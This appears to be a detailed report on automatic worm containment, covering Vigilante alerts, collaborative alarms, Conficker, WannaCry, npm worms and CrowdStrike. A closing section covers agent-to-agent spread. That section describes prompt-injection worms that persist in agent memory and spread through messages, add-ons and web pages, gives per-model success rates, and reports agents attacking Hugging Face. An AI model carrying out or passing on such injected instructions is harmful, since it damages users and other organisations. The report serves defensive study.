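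Later research showed that this danger was general. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that false traffic could prevent a later generator, Polygraph, from producing useful signatures. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) reached a similar conclusion. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) examined the opposite failure, in which a generator produces signatures that block legitimate traffic. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proved that, under common assumptions, an attacker can force any generator that learns patterns from samples to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

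Administrators can keep a list of strings that the system must never block, and they can require evidence from more senders. Both measures make an attack harder, but neither lets a recipient check that a worm exists.

### Alerts that the recipient can test

In *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) designed a warning, called a self-certifying alert, that a recipient can test without trusting the sender. *Can we contain Internet worms?* had already outlined the idea. The alert contains what the recipient needs to reproduce the attack safely on its own computer. If the attack works, the recipient knows that its software has the flaw that the attack exploits.

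The process starts with detectors, which are machines that run a commonly used program under close observation. A detector marks all data that arrives from the network and tracks it as the program copies and uses it. If the program is about to run that data as code, or use it to determine which code runs next, an outsider is probably taking control. The detector then stops the program. This monitoring makes the program very slow, so it suits machines that do not need the program for real work. For instance, a machine without a database can run a decoy copy of the database software. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact the decoy, so it receives hardly any ordinary traffic.

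The detector then assembles an alert that identifies the program, includes the messages that caused the failure, and marks the part of those messages that would have given the attacker control. Before sending the alert, the detector runs the same test that recipients will run. This removes the detector's own false alarms, which are uncommon.

Each recipient keeps a copy of the program in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from the real one. The recipient replaces the marked part of the message with a harmless substitute that only signals that it has taken control, then delivers the message to the copy. If the signal appears, the flaw is real. If it does not appear within a set time, the recipient discards the alert. Either way, the recipient deletes the sandbox and prepares a fresh one.

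A recipient does not accept a filter from the sender either. It builds its own by replaying the attack and recording every condition that the message had to meet on its way to the failure. The filter blocks messages that meet the same conditions, so it also stops many altered copies of the worm. The longer 2008 version of *Vigilante* explains that such a filter is harder to manipulate than a signature drawn from traffic because it comes from analysing the code of the program under attack. The worm's author controls the worm's messages but not that code.

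Some altered copies would still get past such an exact filter, so Vigilante adds a broader one. A message that matches only the broad filter goes to the slow detector for inspection. If the message is harmless, the program still receives it, so a mistake causes only a delay, as with Williamson's throttle.

An alert proves that a flaw exists, but not that a worm is spreading, so someone who discovered a flaw could issue a valid alert when there was no outbreak. That would do little harm, because the exact filter blocks only messages that could exploit the flaw, and no legitimate user needs to send those. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know whether the sender is telling the truth about an outbreak.

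### How fast the alerts are

Costa and colleagues tested their prototype with Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a 2003 worm that attacked Windows. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an alert | 18 | 206 | 2,667 |
| Checking an alert | 10 | 18 | 75 |
| Building a filter | 24 | 273 | 3,402 |

Checking was quick partly because the researchers kept a sandbox running at all times, which took less than 1% of the processor's time. The finished filters took no more than about 2%, even under attack.

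A simulation tested how alerts spread through a network of 500,000 machines. A thousand of these were relays that ran no vulnerable software outside their sandboxes. Each relay checked an alert and then passed it to all its neighbours. The alert had reached almost every vulnerable machine about 2.5 seconds after the worm first probed a detector.

Detectors made up only 0.1% of the susceptible machines, yet each of the three worms infected fewer than 5% of the vulnerable ones. So few detectors were enough because a worm that picks targets at random will infect about 1,000 machines, on average, before it hits a detector, regardless of how fast it spreads. For Slammer, 1,000 machines are 1.3% of the vulnerable population. During the next 2.5 seconds, the infected share would grow to about 1.6%.

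Costa and colleagues treated Slammer's doubling time as 1/β, so their simulated worm doubled about every six seconds, somewhat faster than the real one. The results for Slammer therefore slightly understate how well the system would have worked.

A worm's speed still matters after the first detection. In another simulation, the worm spread eight times as fast as the simulated Slammer, and containment was noticeably worse. By the growth equation, that worm would grow about tenfold in 2.5 seconds. Other researchers had imagined worms that could finish spreading in half a second, before the alert arrived. A worm with a list of known targets might avoid the detectors altogether.

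An attacker could try to delay real alerts by flooding the network with false ones. Relays check each alert before forwarding it, so a false one stops at the first relay. They also limit how many alerts they check from each neighbour. Costa and colleagues simulated a flood of false alerts from every infected machine, without that limit. Detectors on 0.1% of machines still kept infections below 5% for all three worms.

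Vigilante also requires each member to have a certificate from a central authority, so that one attacker can't join under thousands of names. Members must all trust that authority to issue identities properly, though they don't have to trust one another.

Nobody ran Vigilante across the internet, so the evidence for its performance at full scale comes from simulation. Laboratory tests show that machines can generate and check this kind of proof within seconds. Costa and colleagues believed that automatic containment would not be widely used unless false alarms were negligible, and having each recipient run its own test is a strong way to meet that condition.

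### Counting reports from several networks

Other researchers accepted that recipients could not verify a warning, so they relied on the number of warnings instead. A network starts filtering once it receives several reports of an outbreak, even if it has detected nothing itself.

Suppose 100 networks share alarms, each raises one false alarm a day at a random time, and a network starts filtering when it receives a given number of reports within one minute. The table shows how often false alarms alone would trigger filtering. The last column shows how much longer a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds would take to infect that many of the 100 networks than to infect one.

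| Reports required | False triggers | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 a day | none |
| 2 | 7 a day | 8.5 seconds |
| 3 | one every 4 days | 13 seconds |
| 4 | one every 6 months | 17 seconds |

Requiring a few more reports removes nearly all the accidental triggers and delays the response to a fast worm by only a few seconds. But the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often are not. If a popular new file causes a false alarm at one detector, it will probably cause false alarms at many others the same day. The one-minute window also suits only fast worms, because a slow one may never produce four reports in that time.

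*Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari, 2005), from the research institute SRI International, studies one such scheme in detail. Each network's router limits how quickly local machines can make new connections, much as a throttle does. If a machine exceeds the limit, the router sends an alarm to a fixed group of other routers. The limit also slows the worm while alarms accumulate.

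Every router keeps an alert level. Briesemeister and Porras later examined one version of this scheme in *Automatically Deducing Propagation Sequences that Circumvent a Collaborative Worm Defense*. In that version, each report raises the level by three, and the level falls by one at the end of each time step. The router starts filtering when the level reaches 3r, where r is the chosen number of reports, and stops when the level returns to zero.

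If r is two, the router starts filtering when the level reaches six. Two reports in the same step are enough to reach that level. If the reports arrive one step apart, the first has faded to two before the second raises the level to five, so the router needs a third report to start filtering. A single mistaken report fades away after three steps without any effect. If the reports stop after filtering has begun, the filter switches off after six steps.

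The researchers used model checking, in which a computer tries every possible sequence of events in a small model. Most studies had tested defences only against worms that scanned at random, but this method also covered worms that chose the best possible targets. The analysis assumed perfect filters and could handle only about ten networks.

When one report was enough to start filtering, at least one network escaped infection whatever the worm did. When the rule required two or more reports, the computer usually found a sequence in which the worm infected every network. A worm could do this if it knew which routers warned which others, because it could then avoid setting off too many alarms in the same place. Briesemeister and Porras suggested changing the groups at random from time to time, as an earlier scheme called COVERAGE did.

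Saving one network in ten is a very weak guarantee, and few worm writers would have had a map of the alarm groups. Still, the result shows that requiring more reports, which protects against accidents, also makes it easier for a well-informed attacker to spread a worm. The table above leaves out this drawback.

### Partial membership and lying members

*Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms* (Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues, 2005) studied cooperation between firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network. Its analysis and simulations suggested that cooperation could provide 95% containment with only 10% of networks taking part, even if 100 to 1,000 of the firewalls were malicious.

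This looks far better than the earlier simulations of filtering by randomly chosen networks, in which filtering by half of all networks failed to contain Code Red. But the two results may measure different things. Briesemeister and Porras described the finding by Kannan and colleagues as a high degree of containment for the participating firewalls when a worm spread in certain ways. The earlier simulations counted infections among all vulnerable machines, including those in networks that did not take part. A small alliance might therefore protect most of its own members while the worm infected nearly everybody else. Networks would then at least have a selfish reason to join, which they hardly had for installing throttles.

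Members that send false alarms are a greater threat to schemes that count reports than to Vigilante. In SRI's scheme, a router that has sent an alarm must not send another for three steps, so that no single member can set off the whole group. But each router enforces this rule on itself, so one under an attacker's control could send a report at every step, raising its neighbours' alert levels to three, then five, then six. With r set at two, they would start filtering on the third step.

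Recipients could prevent this by counting only one recent report from each sender. An attacker would then need to control r members, or invent them if the scheme did not check identities. Setting r higher makes a false alarm harder to raise, but it also means waiting for more honest members to detect the worm. Dishonest members can also do harm by staying silent. If half the members suppress their alarms, the worm will reach about twice as many members before the rest have sent enough reports, which amounts to roughly one more doubling.

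### Alarms that a recipient cannot verify

Vigilante's test works when the recipient has the vulnerable program, set up the same way, and the same messages cause the same failure every time. Costa and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks might succeed only if events inside the program happen in a particular order. A recipient could then reject a genuine alert. A machine without the program can't check the alert at all, which is one reason to have relays that keep sandboxed copies of many programs.

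A recipient also can't verify a report of what happened on somebody else's network, such as "this string came from 30 different senders" or "one of my machines is scanning." All the alarms in SRI's scheme are of this kind. The recipient can look for the same pattern in its own traffic, but by the time the pattern appears there, the worm has arrived. Alarms about worms that spread by persuading people to open an email attachment are also hard to verify, because these worms may not exploit any flaw in a program, which leaves no failure to reproduce. A warning that another company's AI agent has started to behave harmfully would be equally hard to check if the recipient had no copy of the agent to test, or if the agent did not behave the same way every time.

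A network that receives an alarm like these can limit the harm if the alarm is false. Singh and colleagues suggested slowing traffic that matches a signature while the evidence is moderate, and blocking it only if the number of senders and recipients continues to rise. A harmless string would probably never reach the higher count, and the network could then stop slowing the traffic. A forged alarm with moderate support would slow some legitimate traffic for a while instead of stopping it. But a real worm would keep spreading, though more slowly, until the evidence was strong enough to block it.

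## What happened when stops were used in real outbreaks

In the large outbreaks after Slammer, people made nearly all the decisions to stop a worm, and how fast they acted depended heavily on how many of them had to agree. One researcher halted WannaCry within hours by registering a domain name, while more than a hundred organisations had to work together to block Conficker's domain names.

The table compares these cases with several outbreaks in npm, a public software library run by one company, and with three automatic actions that damaged healthy machines. Of those three, only Welchia involved an outbreak. The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures were caused by faulty protective updates that the companies' systems sent automatically, not by outbreak triggers that misfired.

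| Case | What prompted the action | Who or what decided | Time taken | What it covered | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Researchers worked out which domains the worm would contact | Registries and security firms, by agreement | 74 days from release to a joint plan | The worm's source of new instructions | Nothing reported |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | A researcher noticed an unregistered domain in the code | One person, unaware of the effect | About 7 hours | Every new copy that could reach the domain | Nothing reported |
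| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | A report to GitHub | GitHub | Not published | More than 500 packages | Nothing reported |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Infected packages came to light | Package owners and npm | 5 to 6 hours at two companies | Packages in the registry | Nothing reported |
| TanStack, May 2026 | An outside researcher's report | Maintainers, then npm | Up to 30 minutes to the report, hours more to removal | 84 package versions | Nothing reported |
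| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Researchers' reports | Package owners and npm | Still spreading after nearly 4 hours | Packages in the registry | Revoking stolen credentials could set off an attack |
| Welchia, August 2003 | The Blaster outbreak | An anonymous author, then the worm itself | A week after Blaster | Any vulnerable machine it reached | Congested networks, forced restarts |
| McAfee, April 2010 | A routine update | Software, using a faulty definition | Withdrawn within hours | Windows XP machines that took the update | Repeated restarts, lost network access |
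| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A routine update | Software, after a faulty automatic check | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | About 8.5 million machines | Machines crashed and could not restart |

### Conficker and the hundred registries

Conficker began infecting Windows machines on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Every day, each infected machine computed a new list of 250 domain names and tried to fetch instructions from them. The worm's operators could compute the same list, so they only had to register one of the names and put their instructions there. Researchers who had reverse-engineered the code could also compute the list, and they set out to register or block the names first. This cut infected machines off from the operators, but the machines could still infect others.

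*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, describes the effort to block the domain names used by the worm. The firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money, and on 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the cost. Six days later, at a meeting in Atlanta, the companies that run .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to do the blocking themselves. By then the worm had been spreading for 74 days.

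The worm's authors soon responded with a new version, which Microsoft learned of on 20 February. From 1 April it would draw on 50,000 domain names a day, under more than 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk). The authors still needed only one free name, so the defenders now needed the operator of every one of these top-level domains to block its whole list. If each operator independently had a 99% chance of doing so on a given day, the original five would all have succeeded on 95% of days, but all 110 on only 33%. Each machine tried only a selection of the names, so one missed name would have let the authors reach only some of the infected machines.

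Some national operators refused to block anything without a court order, and Piscitello noted that even a day's wait matters when the list changes daily. Others did not respond, and in some cases ICANN's records led to someone with no authority to act. The operators also had to check each list for names that real websites already used. They still blocked a very large number of names. According to *Conficker*, a news report from shortly before 1 April, the registry operator Afilias alone had blocked more than 300,000.

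The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 of the people involved in containing the Conficker worm. Nearly all of them thought they had kept the worm's author from taking control of the infected machines, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows what the author meant to do. Nearly a million machines updated to a new version of the worm despite the blocking of domain names it used for updates. The new version let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, so the worm relied less on those domain names.

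About seven million machines were still infected according to an October 2009 estimate, and the group regarded its inability to clean them up as its biggest failure.

Piscitello concluded that the response had depended on volunteers and personal contacts, who might not be available next time. ICANN afterwards set up a fast procedure for registries to request emergency waivers of parts of their ICANN contracts. This meant one less negotiation in the next outbreak, but some operators would still want a court order.

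### WannaCry and the domain nobody had registered

WannaCry encrypted the files on a machine and demanded payment to restore them. It began spreading at about 07:44 UTC on Friday 12 May 2017, through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact an unregistered domain with a long nonsense name, and shut down if a server answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain at about 15:03 UTC for roughly ten dollars. He routinely registered domains he found in malicious programs to count the infected machines that contacted them, and he learned only afterwards that registering this one had stopped the outbreak.

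WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England in the seven hours before Hutchins registered the domain. His registration took effect worldwide without anyone else's cooperation, because every new copy of the worm checked that domain. The Conficker group, by contrast, had to persuade each registry in turn.

The stop did not restore any files, and it did not work on networks where machines could not reach the domain directly. An administrator who blocked the strange domain as a precaution would have allowed the worm to run again.

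Defenders cannot count on an attacker to include such a check. The usual explanation for WannaCry's check is that its author wanted to detect when researchers were running the worm in a sealed test environment, where any domain may appear to answer. The developers of a legitimate system could include such a check on purpose, by having each copy look for a central signal before it runs.

### Worms in a registry with one owner

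JavaScript programmers take much of their code from npm, GitHub's registry of ready-made packages. Many of these packages depend on dozens of others. Until recently, installing a package could automatically run a script it contained.

When a developer installed a package infected with the Shai-Hulud worm, a script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, the script used it to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. The worm did not need to scan for victims because they downloaded it from the registry themselves.

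KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the worm altered its first package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. GitHub learned of the worm the same day, according to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The company removed more than 500 compromised packages and then blocked any new upload that contained known traces of the worm. Every copy had to pass through the registry, so this block acted as a content filter with complete coverage, which the internet never had against Slammer. GitHub did not say when it removed the packages, so outsiders can't work out how long the removals took.

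The timings are better documented for the second version, in November. Trigger.dev, an affected software company, dates the first infected packages to 04:11 UTC on 24 November. ilert, summarising a report by another victim, PostHog, gives the same start time and says PostHog's packages remained dangerous until 09:30, a little over five hours later. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* gives a figure of about six hours for 17 packages from the software company Postman.

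The worm kept infecting other packages after that. Datadog Security Labs saw the last newly infected package at 18:00, nearly 14 hours after the start, and suspected that npm had by then acted to stop the worm. CyberScoop reported that the uploads had begun the previous Friday, in which case all these intervals are too short.

At about 20:27 that evening, more than 16 hours after the first infected packages appeared, an engineer at Trigger.dev installed one. An infected version was evidently still available from the registry or a stored copy. Removing infected packages protects only people who have not yet downloaded the worm, and only once every copy is gone. It does not protect credentials that the worm has already stolen.

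### The half hour before anyone notices

In May 2026 a related attack hit TanStack, a family of widely used packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker tricked the project's automated release system into publishing 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Those versions could spread to other packages the same way Shai-Hulud did.

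TanStack's *Postmortem* dates the first malicious versions to 19:20 UTC on 11 May. An outside researcher reported them at about 19:50 and also told npm, although the document's summary puts public detection within 20 minutes. The maintainers responded at about 20:00, asked npm to remove the files at about 20:30, and at about 21:00 began marking the versions as unsafe, which warns people but does not stop them from installing a package.

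TanStack could not delete most of the malicious versions itself, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. npm adopted this rule after a developer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad in 2016 and broke thousands of other people's programs. The rule prevents that kind of damage, but in May 2026 it meant that TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove the versions, which TanStack said added hours. A central operator makes a complete stop possible, but how fast the stop happens depends on how quickly that operator acts.

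The attack was also easier to notice because the malicious code broke the project's tests. TanStack thought a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

ChainDrop, a worm from the same family, infected 444 packages and 2,212 package versions in under four hours and was still spreading, according to the security vendor StepSecurity (2026). The first malicious release, of a package called keyv, appeared at 09:35 UTC on 4 August 2026, about half an hour after a malicious change to the project's source code, which Datadog Security Labs found. If the worm began with one package and grew steadily, the number of infected packages doubled about every 27 minutes, roughly as fast as the real Code Red.

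That estimate is rough because the counts differ. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) says that one tracking firm had verified only 353 versions of 79 packages, while another reported 1,381 versions of 868, and that nobody could reproduce the larger totals from public lists. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300 versions two days later. If 79 packages is the right figure for the first four hours, the doubling time was closer to 38 minutes. The first victim also controlled several packages, so the growth was probably uneven. On either figure, a report within half an hour would come after about one doubling, but a removal that took six hours would come after nine or more, unless the worm had already run out of victims.

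### When the obvious stop sets off the damage

The standard first response to stolen credentials is to revoke them. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) warned that this was the wrong first step against ChainDrop, because revoking the stolen token armed the worm's payload.

Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by a law firm, describes a similar trap in a malicious release from October 2026. The program kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If someone revoked it, the program could delete the contents of the user's home directory, so a responder would have to disconnect or clean the machine before revoking the token.

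Two months before ChainDrop, GitHub introduced a tool that lets companies revoke all of a user's credentials at once. A rule that automatically revoked credentials at the first sign of theft would have been reasonable for most earlier attacks, but it might have destroyed data in this one. Attackers can study a predictable response and prepare for it, as Conficker's creators did. People can make the same mistake as the rule, but they can more easily take account of a warning such as the one from SANS, which may come after an automatic rule has already fired.

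### Holding packages before release

On 28 July 2026 npm introduced its own automatic stop. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), software scans each new package before anyone can install it, then releases it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The scan usually takes about five minutes but sometimes takes 15 or more. Publishers can appeal a block.

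As with the HP throttle, stronger actions do more harm when they are mistaken. Nearly every publisher waits a few minutes, some wait for a reviewer, and only those whose packages look clearly malicious have to appeal. Like the throttle, the scan also has trouble with legitimate programs that behave suspiciously. Security tools may contain code that looks like malware, so their maintainers must now declare what the code is for, and GitHub has been emailing the maintainers it would otherwise block.

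GitHub did not publish rates of missed malware or false alarms, but the early signs are discouraging. ChainDrop broke out one week after the announcement. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the scan had missed four new npm releases carrying a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* had welcomed the change but doubted that it would help much, because hundreds of malicious packages were being published every day despite GitHub's existing detection.

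Delaying installation of new packages can help even when a scan misses the worm, because it gives other people time to look. In the October case that Mishcon de Reya describes, researchers detected a malicious release from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after it appeared. Detecting TanStack's malicious release took 20 to 30 minutes. If npm let researchers inspect new packages for an hour before anybody could install them, and they looked just as quickly, they would have caught both releases before there were any victims.

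Some of GitHub's newer defaults already work this way. Since July 2026, GitHub has made Dependabot, its tool for updating the packages a project uses, wait until a version is three days old. Security fixes are exempt because delaying them would leave known flaws open. A rule from June blocks an important npm account from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a theft. Both delays start and end automatically, so staff don't have a queue of cases to release.

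Three days is far longer than researchers needed in the TanStack and Tensorlake cases, but some worms stay hidden longer. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes one that hid in files too large for GitHub's search to index. Researchers found it in 42 GitHub projects in October 2026, with traces going back to July, so a three-day delay would not have stopped it.

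### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

Blaster began spreading among Windows machines on 11 August 2003. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine, all without the owner's permission. It was programmed to remove itself in 2004, but nobody could recall it once it was released.

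Welchia tested whether an address was in use by sending it a short signal called a ping, and the pings from all its copies congested many networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005), a set of lecture slides, uses the worm's other name, "Nachia", and attributes to it most of the infections that people blamed on Blaster.

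A helpful worm causes congestion because it has to find vulnerable machines at least as quickly as the harmful worm to reach them first. That requires at least as much scanning, which adds to the harmful worm's traffic. Paxson thought software that writes and tests patches during an outbreak was less crazy than it sounded, but he didn't say the same of software that would turn a captured worm into a disinfecting one. A patch sent through an ordinary update channel doesn't have to search for machines, and someone can withdraw it.

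### McAfee and CrowdStrike

Ordinary update channels carry a different risk, since one mistake reaches every customer at almost the same time. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent out a routine update to the definitions its antivirus software used to recognise malware. One definition was meant to detect Wecorl, a malicious program that had exploited the same Windows flaw as Conficker. On machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, that definition matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. The antivirus software quarantined the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

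McAfee withdrew the update within hours and estimated that it had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. Machines without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

CrowdStrike's failure was similar but larger. The company says it released an update to its Falcon security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The update defined suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. It referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and an automatic check failed to catch the mismatch. When the software tried to read the missing piece, Windows crashed.

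Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Some were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were running again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Neither failure shows how often an outbreak detector would raise a false alarm, because no detector triggered either one. The failures do show how badly an automatic protective action can go wrong when it reaches every machine at once and the machines cannot undo it. By contrast, the throttle's one-second delays ended by themselves, and Zou and colleagues' quarantines ended after ten seconds.

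The faults were also not independent. All the affected McAfee customers had the same false alarm on the same day because they had installed the same virus definition. CrowdStrike had tested new versions of its software in stages and let customers delay them, but it had sent this kind of update to everyone at once. It later began releasing these updates in stages too. Staged release suits routine improvements, but in a fast outbreak the last machines to be updated might get their protection too late.

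### Products that isolate machines today

Many companies now use security software that can cut off a machine or suspend an account without human approval. Most of these products target intruders who move through one organisation's network, often to encrypt its files. For example, Microsoft reported in October 2023 that its Defender product had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August by automatically containing compromised accounts.

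That figure is the vendor's own estimate of what would have happened without the product. It also leaves out the healthy accounts that the software suspended by mistake, so nobody can judge whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Independent measurements from real attacks are scarce. The randomised trial of walled gardens measured how quickly customers cleaned their devices, not how well isolation contained an outbreak.

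### Why worms like Slammer became rare

There is no sign that anyone deployed automatic quarantine across the whole internet. Two years after Slammer, Paxson still described automated coordination and trust between networks as "very hard". Accounts of Conficker in 2009 repeatedly describe mailing lists, conference calls and missing contact details, and would surely have mentioned an automatic system if one had existed.

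Some of the network operators who would have had to run containment did not think stopping worms was their job. In a discussion on the network operators' mailing list after Blaster, one participant explained that internet providers generally treated worms as a matter of capacity planning. Staniford, who by then ran a company that worked on worm containment, replied in *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm* that a big worm could upset such plans. Another participant thought that firms selling access to consumers should filter harmful traffic, but that firms carrying traffic between networks should simply deliver it. Containment in the simulations by Moore and colleagues depended on the firms carrying traffic between networks.

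Fast scanning worms became rare anyway, most likely because of firewalls. In 2004, Service Pack 2 for Windows XP turned on a firewall by default that blocked unsolicited incoming connections. Home routers, which were becoming common, had much the same effect. A scanning worm can't infect a machine if its probes are blocked, even if the machine is unpatched. Like patching before an outbreak, firewalls also slow the worm's spread among the machines that remain exposed. If they protect 90% of the vulnerable machines, the number of infected machines takes ten times as long to double.

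Later outbreaks fit this explanation. Conficker spread particularly well between machines on the same internal network, where people often open the firewall to share files, and later versions also spread on USB drives. WannaCry attacked file sharing too. Paxson had remarked that firewalls did not help against Blaster. He probably meant firewalls at the edge of a company's network, which are easier to get past than a firewall on every machine because one infected laptop could carry the worm inside.

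Faster patching probably also helped, but less. Five weeks after the patch for Code Red's flaw was released, about a third of the worm's victims had installed it. According to the Rendon Group, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch for Conficker's flaw in January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft released it. The two figures come from different methods and populations, but they suggest an improvement. Conficker still infected millions of machines. Patching also helps only if people have time to install the patch before the worm spreads. Witty appeared the day after the flaw it used was announced, and according to Paxson it reached all of its roughly 12,000 targets in 75 minutes.

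Attackers' aims were also changing. In 2005, Paxson thought most worm authors had been writing worms for fun, but he expected criminals to take over because they could sell access to infected machines. An attacker who wants to keep control of a machine has little reason to reveal the infection by flooding the internet with traffic.

The update that switched on the Windows firewall also introduced a limit of ten unfinished connections, so the timing of the decline can't separate the firewall's effect from that of automatic slowing. But the firewall would have blocked another Slammer, which the limit would not even have slowed. Microsoft dropped the limit from Windows in 2009, and worms like Slammer did not return. Nobody ran an experiment, but firewalls explain far more of the decline than any automatic response to an outbreak. Firewalls offer no protection against the npm worms, because developers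 request the infected code themselves.

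## How quickly failures spread among AI agents

Like the developers who installed the npm worms, AI agents request much of what could infect them. They fetch web pages, install add-ons and read one another's messages as part of their work, so firewalls hardly protect them. How long people have to stop a failure among agents depends on how fast it passes from one agent to the next, how fast a single agent does damage, and how long people take to notice.

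These times can differ widely. In laboratory tests, harmful behaviour has taken from about a minute to many hours to reach the next agent or machine, far longer than Slammer needed. A single agent can delete a database in seconds. People have been much slower to respond. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until nine days after it began.

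### Spread through messages and shared files

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the messages it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this by writing messages that the model takes for instructions, a method called prompt injection. If such a message also gets the agent to pass it on, it can spread like a worm, as researchers have shown with AI email assistants. Many newer agents also keep files of settings and memories that they reread whenever they start, so a harmful instruction saved there keeps working after a restart.

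*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of spread on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active copies. The researchers ran several agents on one computer, linked them through a simulated chat channel and infected one by hand. They counted a trial as a success if a second agent saved the harmful instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on, all without human help.

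The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate ranged from 40% for agents running the language model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those running Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through add-on packages worked in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The infected agent could try up to three times, and the retries raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

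The researchers also started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1. Those that used direct messages averaged only 3.0, because each agent reworded the message, gradually making it less effective. Copies of Slammer, by contrast, were identical. An outbreak that relied on direct messages might fade by itself, although chains of five hops are too short to show this. An attacker could also write messages that survive rewording better. Zha and Wang (2026) did so with the help of an automated search in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*.

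### How long a hop takes

Zhang and colleagues published a timestamped record of one infection. The second agent saved the instruction within 25 seconds of the first message arriving, and was ready to infect others after 55 seconds. A third agent then joined the chat and accepted the instruction a minute after saying hello. The whole sequence took two minutes and 20 seconds. This is one example from a quiet test channel, but it suggests that an infection takes about a minute to pass from one agent to the next when the target is present and responsive.

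How fast an outbreak grows also depends on how often agents contact one another. The researchers projected the spread among 40,000 agents, with each agent contacting five others per "interaction cycle" and people cleaning 5% of the infected agents per cycle. They did not say how long a cycle lasts, so the table applies their formula, with the average success rate of 63%, to three possible cycle lengths.

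| Length of a cycle | Infections double every | Half the agents infected after |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 30 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Half an hour | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| One day | 12 hours | 8 days |

The same attack could therefore spread almost as fast as Slammer, somewhat faster than Code Red, or slowly enough for people to discuss a response. These agents probably couldn't reach the speed in the top row, since each would have to hold five one-minute conversations at once. Nobody has published measurements of how often real agents contact new ones, and without them the projection can't be converted into clock time.

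Even when measuring time in cycles, the paper gives two different estimates of how fast infection spreads. In one passage, it says that agents using the most compliant model would be almost completely infected within about five cycles. But its formula implies that infections multiply by 5.2 each cycle, so one infected agent would lead to only about 3,800 after five cycles, less than a tenth of the total. A later passage gives seven to eight cycles, which fits the formula.

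The projection also assumes that any agent can reach any other equally easily. That was reasonable for worms that picked addresses at random, but agents mostly communicate within particular companies, chat groups and marketplaces. An outbreak might therefore spread quickly through one group and take much longer to reach the next.

People cleaning up infected agents one at a time would have to work very fast. Even if they cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% of all agents would remain infected in the long run, depending on the model. By the same formula, to end the outbreak they would have to clean at least 67% per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the most compliant. Whether people could clean fast enough to stay below the epidemic threshold depends on whether a cycle lasts a minute or a day.

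Zha and Wang studied three other agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. In each framework, and in a chain that crossed from one framework to another, the attack infected three agents in a row with no human action after the first message. They reported no failed attempts with either of the two language models they tested.

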